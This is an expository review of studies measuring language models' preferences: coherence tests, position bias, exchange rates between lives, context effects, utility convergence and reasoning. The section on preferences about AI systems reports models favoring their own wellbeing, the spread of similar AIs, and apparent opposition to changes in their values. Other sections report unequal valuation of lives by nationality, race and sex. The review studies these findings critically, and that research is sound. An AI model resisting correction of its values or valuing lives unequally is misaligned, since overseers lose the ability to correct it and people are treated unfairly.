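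The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports utilities for seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in the areas of religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices left out of the fit, and at least 89% for every model in every area. They fit the choices of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, about as well as those of the others. The paper's main question is whether such utilities influence what models do, which a good fit cannot settle.

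### When position decides the answer

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the two options because models often favor the option in a particular position. In close choices, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome had that label. The team argues that models answer this way when they are indifferent, since the question has no option for indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000.

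Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted the remaining choices much better. But a simple bias toward "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would decide close choices but not those where the model has a strong preference. Under either explanation, the car and $3,000 are close in utility, so averaging is a reasonable way to estimate how much the model values them.

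### Ranking moral violations

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the coherence of models' moral choices and treated the two orders separately. They used the vignettes based on Moral Foundations Theory, sorted into violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. A model had to choose the morally worse of two violations, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers.

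The seven principles form 21 pairs. The team prepared six blocks of vignettes, from the most to the least severe, and presented each block in two orders, which gave 12 choice sets for each of five models, or 60 in total. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the start of its reply, instead of sampling answers. They could not do this with Claude, whose developer doesn't provide the probabilities, or with any model in reasoning mode.

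They applied three tests of transitive choice to each set:

- The weak utility model requires a single ranking of the seven violations. In every pair, the model must give the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50%.
- The high certainty model requires the same with a probability of at least 90%.
- The general random utility model allows several rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice. This still limits the probabilities. If A is worse than B in 90% of the draws, and B is worse than C in 90%, then A must be worse than C in at least 80%.

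The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

| Model | Single ranking | Single ranking at 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The models passed the single-ranking test in 36 of 60 sets, far more often than chance would predict. Random answers would pass only 0.24% of the time, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 two-way questions fit a ranking. But only GPT-5.2 often followed its ranking with much certainty.

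Reversing the order of the two situations often changed the result. Of the 30 combinations of model and block, eight passed the single-ranking test in one order and failed it in the other. In 26, the ranking or the list of cycles changed. The 26 include both small and large changes. In GPT-5.2's first block, only the adjacent categories authority and sanctity swapped places. In Grok's fourth block, physical care went from the worst violation to the second-least serious, and most of the ranking reversed.

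Such a reversal suggests that the model was choosing largely by position. When a model chooses this way, a set can also pass for the wrong reason. If the pairs follow a fixed list of principles, with fairness always before loyalty, for example, a model that always picked the first situation would pass even the 90% test, and its ranking would just repeat the list. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary for weighing moral values but not as sufficient evidence of it.

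### How averaging can create a ranking

Studies of models' morals commonly average over questions and formats. To see what averaging can hide, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and repeated the tests. Every model except Llama 4 passed both the single-ranking and mixture tests, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture test in all 12 sets. The four models' rankings were very similar, with physical care first and loyalty last.

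Wasson and colleagues write that none of these average rankings matched any of the same model's separate rankings. Their detailed results confirm this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

A small example shows how averaging can produce a ranking that is absent from the data. Suppose a model compares acts A, B and C in two sets, with these probabilities:

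| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In set 1, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In set 2, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Neither set fits a single ranking or a mixture of rankings, but the average of the two sets fits the ranking A, B, C.

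Averaging can also destroy a ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which one set has probabilities of 90%, 60% and 90% for the same three comparisons, and another has 20%, 90% and 0%. Each set fits a ranking, but their averages of 55%, 75% and 45% form a cycle. But an average of sets that all pass the mixture test must also pass it, so averaging can only make a model look better on that test.

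Averaging over the two orders can cancel a position bias, but averaging over the six blocks can mislead because the blocks describe different acts. A model may reasonably rank serious violations differently from mild ones, so the average need not describe any choice it would make. Wasson and colleagues averaged over blocks and orders together, so their results do not show how much each kind of averaging contributed to the tidy rankings. The vignettes may also explain part of the shared ranking, since in every block people rated the violation of physical care as more serious than the violation of loyalty.

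### How far the two studies conflict

The studies by Mazeika's and Wasson's teams found similar rates of cycles, although their conclusions seem opposed. Each of Wasson's 60 sets of seven principles contains 35 triples, for a total of 2,100. The detailed results list 39 cycles among them, or just under 2%. The rate for the largest models in Mazeika's study was under 1%. Both rates are far below the 25% that random choices would produce.

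The pass rates look much worse because a set fails if it contains even one cycle. If 1% of triples were cyclic, independently of one another, about 30% of sets would contain at least one cycle. In Wasson's study, 40% of sets did.

The moral choices were also harder, because Wasson's blocks grouped violations of roughly similar severity, while many of Mazeika's pairs had an obvious answer. The test also counts a probability of 51% as a preference. A model that gave 51% to each step of a cycle would be almost indifferent between the three acts, but the set would still fail, as it would at 99%.

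Researchers disagree about when to pool a model's answers across the two orders in which a pair of options can be presented. Mazeika and colleagues combined the two orders before they looked for a ranking, while Wasson and colleagues argue that researchers should first establish that the separate answers have a structure. Both findings can be true. GPT-4o may have a stable ranking of very different outcomes once position effects cancel out, while Grok's answer to a close moral question depends on which act comes first. The first finding helps predict a model's choices on average, but averaging doesn't help a person who asks for a single moral judgment.

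Mazeika and colleagues asked the models to answer with a single letter, and Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

### How coherent people are

People's moral choices vary too. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of test to 28 people. Each person's choices were consistent with both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. The version that allowed little error did poorly, as it did for the models. A statistical comparison favored the idea that people's moral preferences are transitive but uncertain. According to Wasson and colleagues, most of these people ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as the models did on average.

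All 28 people passed the single-ranking test, but only 36 of the models' 60 sets did. The test was stricter for the models, so this difference does not show that people are more coherent. Researchers must estimate a person's probabilities from a limited number of choices, and a statistical test rejects a ranking only when the choices depart from it by more than chance could explain. The models' probabilities were known directly, so even a tiny departure counted. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as an example of research that aggregates responses, so the closer comparison may be with the models' averaged choices, where four of the five passed both tests.

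A fair comparison would sample each model's answers as often as people's and analyze both the same way. It would also measure order effects in both, since Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models.

Some changes of ranking are coherent. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes a study in which people judged how many civilians should be sacrificed in 21 versions of a war dilemma. The researchers expected people to accept at least as many civilian deaths when the civilians were willing participants as when they were not. Accepting more deaths in that case is reasonable because consent is morally relevant, unlike an option's position on the page.

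### One ranking or several

Cycles could arise because a model contains several coherent rankings and its answers draw on different ones, as with the voters in Condorcet's paradox. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models. They showed each model every pair of 50 characters from the Moral Machine and asked whom to sacrifice, using four wordings of the question and presenting each pair in both orders. They ran the same kind of comparison on jokes, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes.

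Chawla and colleagues started from a stricter condition than the one behind Wasson's single-ranking test. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models violated this condition significantly even when the wording and order stayed fixed. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices.

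That conclusion is too strong, because their test assumes every item is equally noisy. Thurstone's model, as Mazeika and colleagues used it, gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4. A then beats B about 99% of the time but beats C only about 84%, which violates the condition even though there is a single ranking.

Cyclic preferences are harder to attribute to noise. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Independent noise around a single ranking could not make all three choices more likely than their alternatives.

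In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted left-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and the half-lives. A mixture can predict better without fitting exactly, which may be why Wasson and colleagues found so few sets that passed their mixture test.

The Moral Machine results also show that a model's preferences can be coherent without representing people's. One ranking, which favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, but describing the human choices took three. The largest of these, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's, while another, with 26%, favored lawful and high-status people over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's choices were more coherent than the pooled human choices because they left out the minority's ranking.

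Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model is like a parliament of different value systems. But DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to their factual questions about city populations also required several rankings, two of which placed Denver third while the most common one placed it 41st. Different values would not explain this inconsistency about a fact, so some of the multiple rankings in moral choices may also reflect confusion. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the task a model is carrying out can also shift its fitted utilities.

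### Improved options and dollar amounts

A utility function may fit one list of outcomes but fail when the outcomes change slightly. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with outcomes from Mazeika's list. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, forming seven-step ladders, and kept 100 ladders after human review and checks by GPT-5.5.

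They then compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. As the outcome improves, the model should choose it at least as often as before. The table shows how often this held across all seven steps for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, so studies without it may understate how coherent current models can be. Size did not help consistently, since Mini beat the full model in both settings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, because they included far weaker models. Coherence may rise with ability up to a point and then level off.

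A single different answer out of 20 can make a model fail the test. Some models may also fail because they disagree with GPT-5.5 about which version is better. However, a model that always preferred the other statement would pass even if it ignored the improvements, because its choices would never decline.

The evidence is mixed on whether models meet economists' other requirements for coherent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of six, including completeness and transitivity. The models generally responded to the economic content of a menu and not to its irrelevant features, but adding irrelevant alternatives could still affect their choices.

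Preferences stated in dollars must be consistent in their amounts as well as their ranking. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another. If both flights have the same listed price, the model should also estimate that the second could cost $80 more before the traveler became indifferent between them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. Each question came with a description of what the user wanted.

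For each model, the team looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the answers. Five of the six models gave answers that were inconsistent with a single utility function in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth did so in at least one group. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The direct comparison differed from the separate valuations by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The two methods favored opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of cases.

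The models were estimating someone else's preferences, and the choices were not moral ones. Ford and colleagues also did not test people, whose stated willingness to pay is known to depend on how researchers ask. Their finding is compatible with a stable ranking, because a model can order three hotel rooms the same way every time and still give price differences that don't add up. But it is a reason for caution about exchange rates, which depend on the distances between utilities and therefore need stronger evidence than a consistent order.

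## What the preferences contain and how they change with scale

A coherent ranking can favor almost anything, so researchers have also examined what models' rankings favor. The results that drew the most attention are exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good equal one unit of another under a model's fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices imply an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life.

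### From utilities to exchange rates

To calculate such rates, the team had GPT-4o choose between different quantities of different goods, such as some number of people from one country or another being saved from a terminal illness. They fitted a utility to each quantity as before, then fitted a curve to the utilities for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of units and ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln 1 is 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a measures how quickly utility rises with quantity. Every tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 × a to the utility, so going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000.

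Suppose a is 1 for two countries, while b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Saving one person from the second country has a utility of 2.3. Saving N people from the first country has the same utility when ln N is 2.3, so N is about 10. When two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^((gap in b)/a).

Because of this exponent, small differences in utility can become large ratios, especially when the slope is shallow. Suppose the utilities of one person from each country differ by 0.69. With variances of 0.5 in Thurstone's model, the chooser picks the favored person about 75% of the time. If the slope a is 1, the exchange rate is two to one. If a is 0.3, the rate is ten to one, although the chooser still picks the favored person about 75% of the time. A high rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of people.

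If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of people being compared. Suppose the first country has a = 1 and b = 0, and the second has a = 0.5 and b = 2.3. One person from the second country then has the same utility as about ten from the first, but 100 people from the second have the same utility as only about 100 from the first. Mazeika and colleagues combined conversions in both directions to get one rate for each pair, and left out goods whose utilities did not closely fit a logarithmic curve.

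### Unequal lives

In GPT-4o's utilities, an American life was worth much less than a Chinese life, and a Chinese life less than a Pakistani one. About ten Christian lives were worth as much as one atheist's. Mazeika and colleagues call these biases morally concerning, and note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Later measurements with a similar method cover about ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. GPT-5 valued lives almost equally across racial groups, except for white lives, which it valued at about a twentieth of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. Most models favored women over men, by a factor of about 1.5 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.35 in GPT-5 Mini. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across both race and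 sex.

The results on immigration suggest that wording accounts for part of these differences. Among the groups tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second from last, though both phrases describe the same people. A utility fitted to a phrase includes its connotations. Writers who say "illegal aliens" tend to be hostile to the people they describe, and a model could learn that association without having a settled view of how much those people's lives matter.

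The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The models choose between named people, companies or countries, answering questions such as which of two people they care about more. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built it, report clear differences in whom the models favor. As in chess ratings, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. These odds do not imply an exchange rate of ten to one, because a model could pick one country over another ten times in eleven without valuing its citizens' lives more highly.

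#### The missing human answers

None of these measurements includes people's answers to the same questions, so they cannot show whether models value lives more unequally than people do. People might also value lives unequally, for instance by favoring their compatriots.

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to a human comparison by simulating politicians. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 political figures and party averages, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden", and compared the resulting utilities for 150 US policies with the models' own. Most models clustered together on the left. The simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump, so the simulation separates well-known politicians. But it reflects how Llama represents them, which may exaggerate their differences or be out of date.

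The team also simulated a citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama 3.3 played six Americans with ages, jobs and incomes drawn from census data. A smaller Llama model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions, and on 90.6% after the team trained it on the assembly's other choices. Training can therefore change a model's fitted preferences, including on questions it has not seen. But no member of the public took part, so the experiment does not show that the new preferences are closer to the public's.

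### What the question leaves open

In public discussion with the researchers, critics of the exchange rates argued that the models may not have understood the choices as trades. The prompt did not say that saving one group meant letting the other die.

A model could instead treat the options as two pieces of news. News that someone in the United States had been saved from malaria would also mean that someone had caught a disease that is rare there, which might point to an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria, where malaria is common, would not raise that concern. A person who valued both lives equally could therefore reasonably prefer the news from Nigeria.

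The researchers replied that they had intended to compare states of the world with an assumed baseline. They had also added that the people "would otherwise die", in case the models were responding to differences in healthcare, but this changed little. They pointed out that terminal illness, unlike malaria, occurs everywhere.

Before the researchers gave these replies, one critic had rerun the experiment with a question in which each option explicitly stated who would be saved and who would die.

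| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original question | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Value of a Nigerian life (Japanese life = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Value of a Muslim life (atheist life = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

When the question described an explicit trade, the order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the inequality disappeared. The researchers answered that an explicit trade describes different states of the world, so its utilities need not match the original ones. This is a reasonable defense of the fitted utilities, but it weakens the published interpretation. The paper reports that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the rate was below two when the question described a trade.

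The critics' other main objection is that a model's ranking of outcomes does not establish that it would act on that ranking. Someone who hears that a model would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life might expect it to recommend that trade in military advice, or to accept ten times the risk of death for American workers if it ran a company. Researchers could test such predictions by giving models these tasks and changing only the nationalities. The exchange-rate experiment did not do this, and the models' answers in it are poor evidence of what they would do when given a long, detailed description of a real case.

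The researchers replied that forced choices are a standard method in behavioral economics, and that hypothetical preferences matter even when nobody acts on them. If a person said they hated people from some country, most listeners would worry even without evidence of violence. This is a good reason to investigate unequal valuations, but it does not support a precise rate. The researchers also accepted that a model has no single utility function, because the rates move much closer to one when it reasons before answering.

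Some of the numerical uncertainty comes from the fitting. The team asked about only some of the pairs, so the fitted utilities occasionally rank $600,000 above $800,000. The researchers report that asking about every pair mostly corrects the order of the dollar amounts, and that utilities fitted to the partial set correlate at more than 0.9 with those from the full set. These errors hardly affect a broad ranking, but a small error in utility can noticeably change an exchange rate, for the reason given above.

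### The same choices in different tasks

People more often ask a model to write something, which requires choices, than ask it which of two states of the world it prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences depend on the deployment context, meaning the task it is doing when it chooses. They used four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script) and a neutral version with no task. The models could write up to 768 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning before choosing.

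The study covers more than 1.2 million choices by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has no human participants because it compares each model with itself.

#### Ranking countries

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, have standard indicators. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts, which gave 60 tests per model. Overall, the choices differed significantly in 37% of the tests.

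Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 tests. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive, with 15. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the question without changing its meaning made a difference in only 10% of the tests, compared with 37% for changing the context. Changing the temperature made a difference in 5%, about what would be expected by chance.

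However, not every change in Claude's answers reflected a change in its values. Its choices differed between contexts in 14 of 20 tests on democracy and life expectancy, but in only 19 of 40 on matters of taste, even though the writing task does not affect which country has the higher life expectancy. Claude may have used different evidence or criteria in different tasks, or it may have answered these questions so consistently within each context that even small differences between contexts were statistically significant. The study also covered only five models from four developers, so it gives limited evidence that capability itself causes the sensitivity to context.

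All five models favored richer, mostly Western countries more under the neutral question than on average, and favored the other countries more when writing a video script. A study that used only the neutral question would therefore have overstated the models' usual preference for richer countries.

#### Comparing outcomes

The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes concerning human lives, money, animals, AI, world events and the model itself. The broad ranking hardly changed with context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, because preventing a nuclear war ranked far above winning a dollar in every context. Still, 61% of outcomes moved significantly within the ranking between at least two contexts. Rankings of outcomes about human life were among the least stable, though Claude's barely changed.

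Exchange rates shifted much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the models. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude. Comparing the highest and lowest of five measurements gives a larger difference than comparing a typical two, and the typical shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Part of either figure is ordinary variation, since repeating the same context five times would not give identical rates.

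These rates are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. If saving a person has a utility of 2 in both contexts, while saving 100 cats has a utility of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, the rate doubles from 2 to 4. The ratio is unstable when a utility is close to zero. If the utility of saving the cats fell from 0.10 to 0.05, the rate would also double, although the utility had barely changed. This probably explains why the most extreme 5% of pairs shifted at least 38-fold on average. The researchers also write that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between contexts, but they measured the change in the utility ratio. Because the utility of money does not rise in proportion to the amount, the change in dollars could be much larger or smaller.

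Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were very stable when they translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long software-engineering records. The two findings are compatible because the software records were unrelated to the choice, whereas the writing tasks gave it a purpose and an audience. Mazeika and colleagues also measured stability mainly by correlation, which can stay very high while exchange rates change a great deal, as it did here.

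The cause of the shifts is unclear. A model writing a Reddit post may apply different values, or it may apply the same values while predicting what a Reddit user would want to say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these explanations. Under either one, a rate measured with a neutral question is a poor guide for someone who relies on the finished article or essay.

### Preferences about AI systems themselves

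Mazeika and colleagues also compared how much models value the wellbeing of different individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one equals a year in full health). GPT-4o's utilities were higher for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American, and higher for the wellbeing of other AI agents than for that of some people. The paper calls this a degree of selfishness.

The outcomes about GPT-4o's own wellbeing called it "you", which the model may not have interpreted as an AI. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued life years for "you" much more than life years for "you" with a note that "you" meant an AI assistant. It valued them even less for an AI assistant not called "you". The study's main list of outcomes also includes receiving a kayak and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, which make more sense for a human reader. If GPT-4o answered as a person would, its choices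 resemble ordinary human self-interest and are weak evidence of how it values AI systems.

In other tests, which described AI systems explicitly, the researchers scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and correlated these scores with each model's utilities. More capable models more strongly disliked outcomes that involved coercive power. They moderately favored other kinds of power, but this preference did not grow with capability. Models also moderately favored outcomes in which AI systems similar to themselves would multiply.

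The researchers also tested how models respond to changes in their own values. If a model preferred outcome A to outcome B, they added a new outcome in which the model would prefer B to A in the future. They then checked whether the model disliked these reversals more when its present preference was stronger. This relationship was stronger in more capable models, and the researchers interpret it as growing opposition among models to having their values changed.

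Growing coherence could also produce this trend. A model needs stable preferences before it can object more to reversing its strong preferences than its weak ones. If it consistently ranks a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike, it has an obvious reason, as a person would, to reject a future in which it prefers the asteroid strike. Mazeika and colleagues do not conclude that current models actively resist changes to their values.

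Context affects these preferences too. Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts. Claude's reasons matter because someone might oppose self-modification either to protect an AI's present values or to keep the AI under human control.

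### Growing more alike

Mazeika and colleagues also used these utilities to compare models with one another. For every pair of models, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of utilities for the same outcomes. Cosine similarity is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The more capable two models were, as measured by the knowledge test MMLU, the more similar their utilities tended to be.

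As a second measure, the researchers grouped each model with the four others closest to it in MMLU score and calculated how much the group's utilities for each outcome varied. This variation also fell as models became more capable. They call the pattern utility convergence and suggest that it comes from training on much the same text.

Some of the measured convergence probably comes from less noise in larger models' answers, since smaller models' choices fit their own utilities less well. Suppose two models have identical values, but random error makes up half of the variance in each model's utilities. Their utilities would correlate at only 0.5. If the error fell to a tenth of the variance, the correlation would rise to 0.9 without any change in values. Researchers could measure this error and correct for it by fitting each model's utilities twice, from separate sets of answers.

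Many of the outcomes also have an obvious order, so models could come to agree about them just by understanding the descriptions better. Convergence on close or controversial choices would be better evidence that models are acquiring the same values.

#### What "more alien" would mean

Convergence between models does not show whether they are moving toward people or away from them. Suppose people's average answer to a question is 5 on a ten-point scale, and three weak models answer 2, 5 and 8. Stronger models could converge in either of two ways:

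| | Models' answers | Average gap between models | Average gap from people's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 2, 5, 8 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Stronger models, toward people | 5, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Stronger models, away from people | 8, 8, 9 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

The claim that models become more alien as they scale concerns the final column, so testing it requires people's answers to the same questions. Comparing only the models could not distinguish the last two rows.

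It also requires a measure of how much people differ from one another. An answer of 9 is much stranger if everyone answers between 4 and 6 than if people's answers cover the whole scale. A suitable measure is therefore

R = (average squared gap between the model and a person) ÷ (average squared gap between two people)

with both averages taken over the same questions. A model that always gave people's average answer would have an R of 0.5, because people are closer to the average than to one another. People themselves have an average R of 1. If people's answers have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a model that answers 9 has an R of 2.5. Models would be growing more alien if R rose with capability, and converging on people if it fell toward 0.5.

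The result would depend on which people the researchers asked, since a model's preferences could become more like those of Americans and less like those of Moroccans. A high R would not necessarily be a fault. If people favor their compatriots, a model that valued all lives equally could differ from them more than one that shared their favoritism.

#### Evidence from choices that are not moral

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with one another and with people on selecting sentences from a document, a task with no moral content. The study used passages that readers had highlighted in 120 web documents for their own purposes. It asked 18 models to rank every sentence by importance and kept each model's top fifth. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model had 14 selected sentences. Two readers shared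 about 4, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared almost 9.

Much of this overlap arises because readers and models both favor sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap that these features would produce by chance. The table shows the remaining overlap as a share of the sentences chosen.

| | Models from 2024 | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
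| Two models | 0.056 | 0.178 |
| A model and a reader | 0.013 | 0.037 |

Agreement with readers rose almost as steeply as agreement between models, despite the paper's title. It leveled off at about 0.040, the level of agreement between two readers, while agreement between models continued to rise. Four models released after the main analysis scored between 0.029 and 0.042 with readers, which fits this pattern. The newer models in the sample were also more often large and proprietary, so the study cannot separate the effects of recency and scale.

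The gap between the two rows is weaker evidence than it seems that models choose differently from people. If every model chose exactly the sentences that most readers favor, the models would agree perfectly with one another but only slightly with any single reader, because readers differ so much. A better comparison is with the consensus of six readers, which had an agreement score of 0.056 with a reader left out of it. The best model reached 84% of that score, GPT-5.4 58% and the median model 37%. Typical models therefore share choices with one another that do not come from the readers' consensus.

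The procedure also made the models look more alike. It used the models' top choices but randomly discarded some highlights from readers who had highlighted more than a fifth of a document. Treating the models the same way reduced the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 from 0.203 to 0.122, still about three times the agreement between two readers. Unlike the readers, the models had also received an instruction.

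*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees, and repeated each question eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an earlier study. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. The human figures come from American students around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could, so the procedures differ.

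When only each model's most frequent answer is counted, models and people had the same favorite in 5 of 14 categories. But 92% of the models' answers matched an answer given by at least one person. The models had converged on a narrow selection of human answers, often not the most popular one.

Parikh found no general trend toward conformity across releases after separating small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist, but several of Claude's fifth-generation models moved away from the common answers. Developers' choices can therefore slow or reverse convergence.

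Parikh's tests of open models also bear on Mazeika's suggestion that shared training text causes convergence. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the most common answer across the 105 models made up 23% of answers before post-training and 54% after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. But even before post-training, the model gave that answer the highest probability among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. The shared preference apparently came from pretraining, and post-training made the model express it much more consistently.

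Neither study shows how models converge on moral questions, where developers train the answers more deliberately. In the Moral Machine studies, larger open models tended to be closer to people, though newer versions often were not. Mazeika and colleagues also found a more human pattern in larger models when they had models choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. As models got larger, their choices more closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research had found in people. To test directly whether models' broader values are becoming more alien, researchers could ask a representative sample of people to choose between the pairs from Mazeika's 500 outcomes, then calculate R for each model.

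## What longer reasoning does to moral judgments

Most of the moral judgments described so far came from models that answered at once or after a few sentences. Many current models can first write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning, and views differ on how this should affect their verdicts. Reasoning might correct biases, because working through a case could reveal that the order of the options or a victim's nationality is irrelevant. It might make models more utilitarian, to the point of approving sacrifices that most people reject. Or it might only supply new justifications for the same verdicts.

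The utilitarian prediction comes from psychology. Joshua Greene has argued that people reach utilitarian judgments through slow, deliberate thinking, while deontological judgments depend more on emotion and context. The philosopher Frances Kamm replies that this would not make deontological judgments worse.

### The dispute over a "utilitarian turn"

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o, which answers directly, with o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They asked each model 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, and 1,000 times whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The prompts named the dilemmas without describing them ("You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?"). The researchers also asked for a yes or no and, to check that the model had understood the case,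 the number of people who would die.

| Answer | Lever, GPT-4o | Lever, o1-mini | Footbridge, GPT-4o | Footbridge, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| No clear answer | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

Among responses that weren't refusals, o1-mini recommended pushing the man 60% of the time, while GPT-4o never did. Pfeffer and colleagues saw a systematic shift in ChatGPT's ethical stance and asked whether smarter models are more susceptible to "the moral arithmetic of utilitarianism". But the two models differ in training as well as reasoning, and the researchers used only one wording per dilemma.

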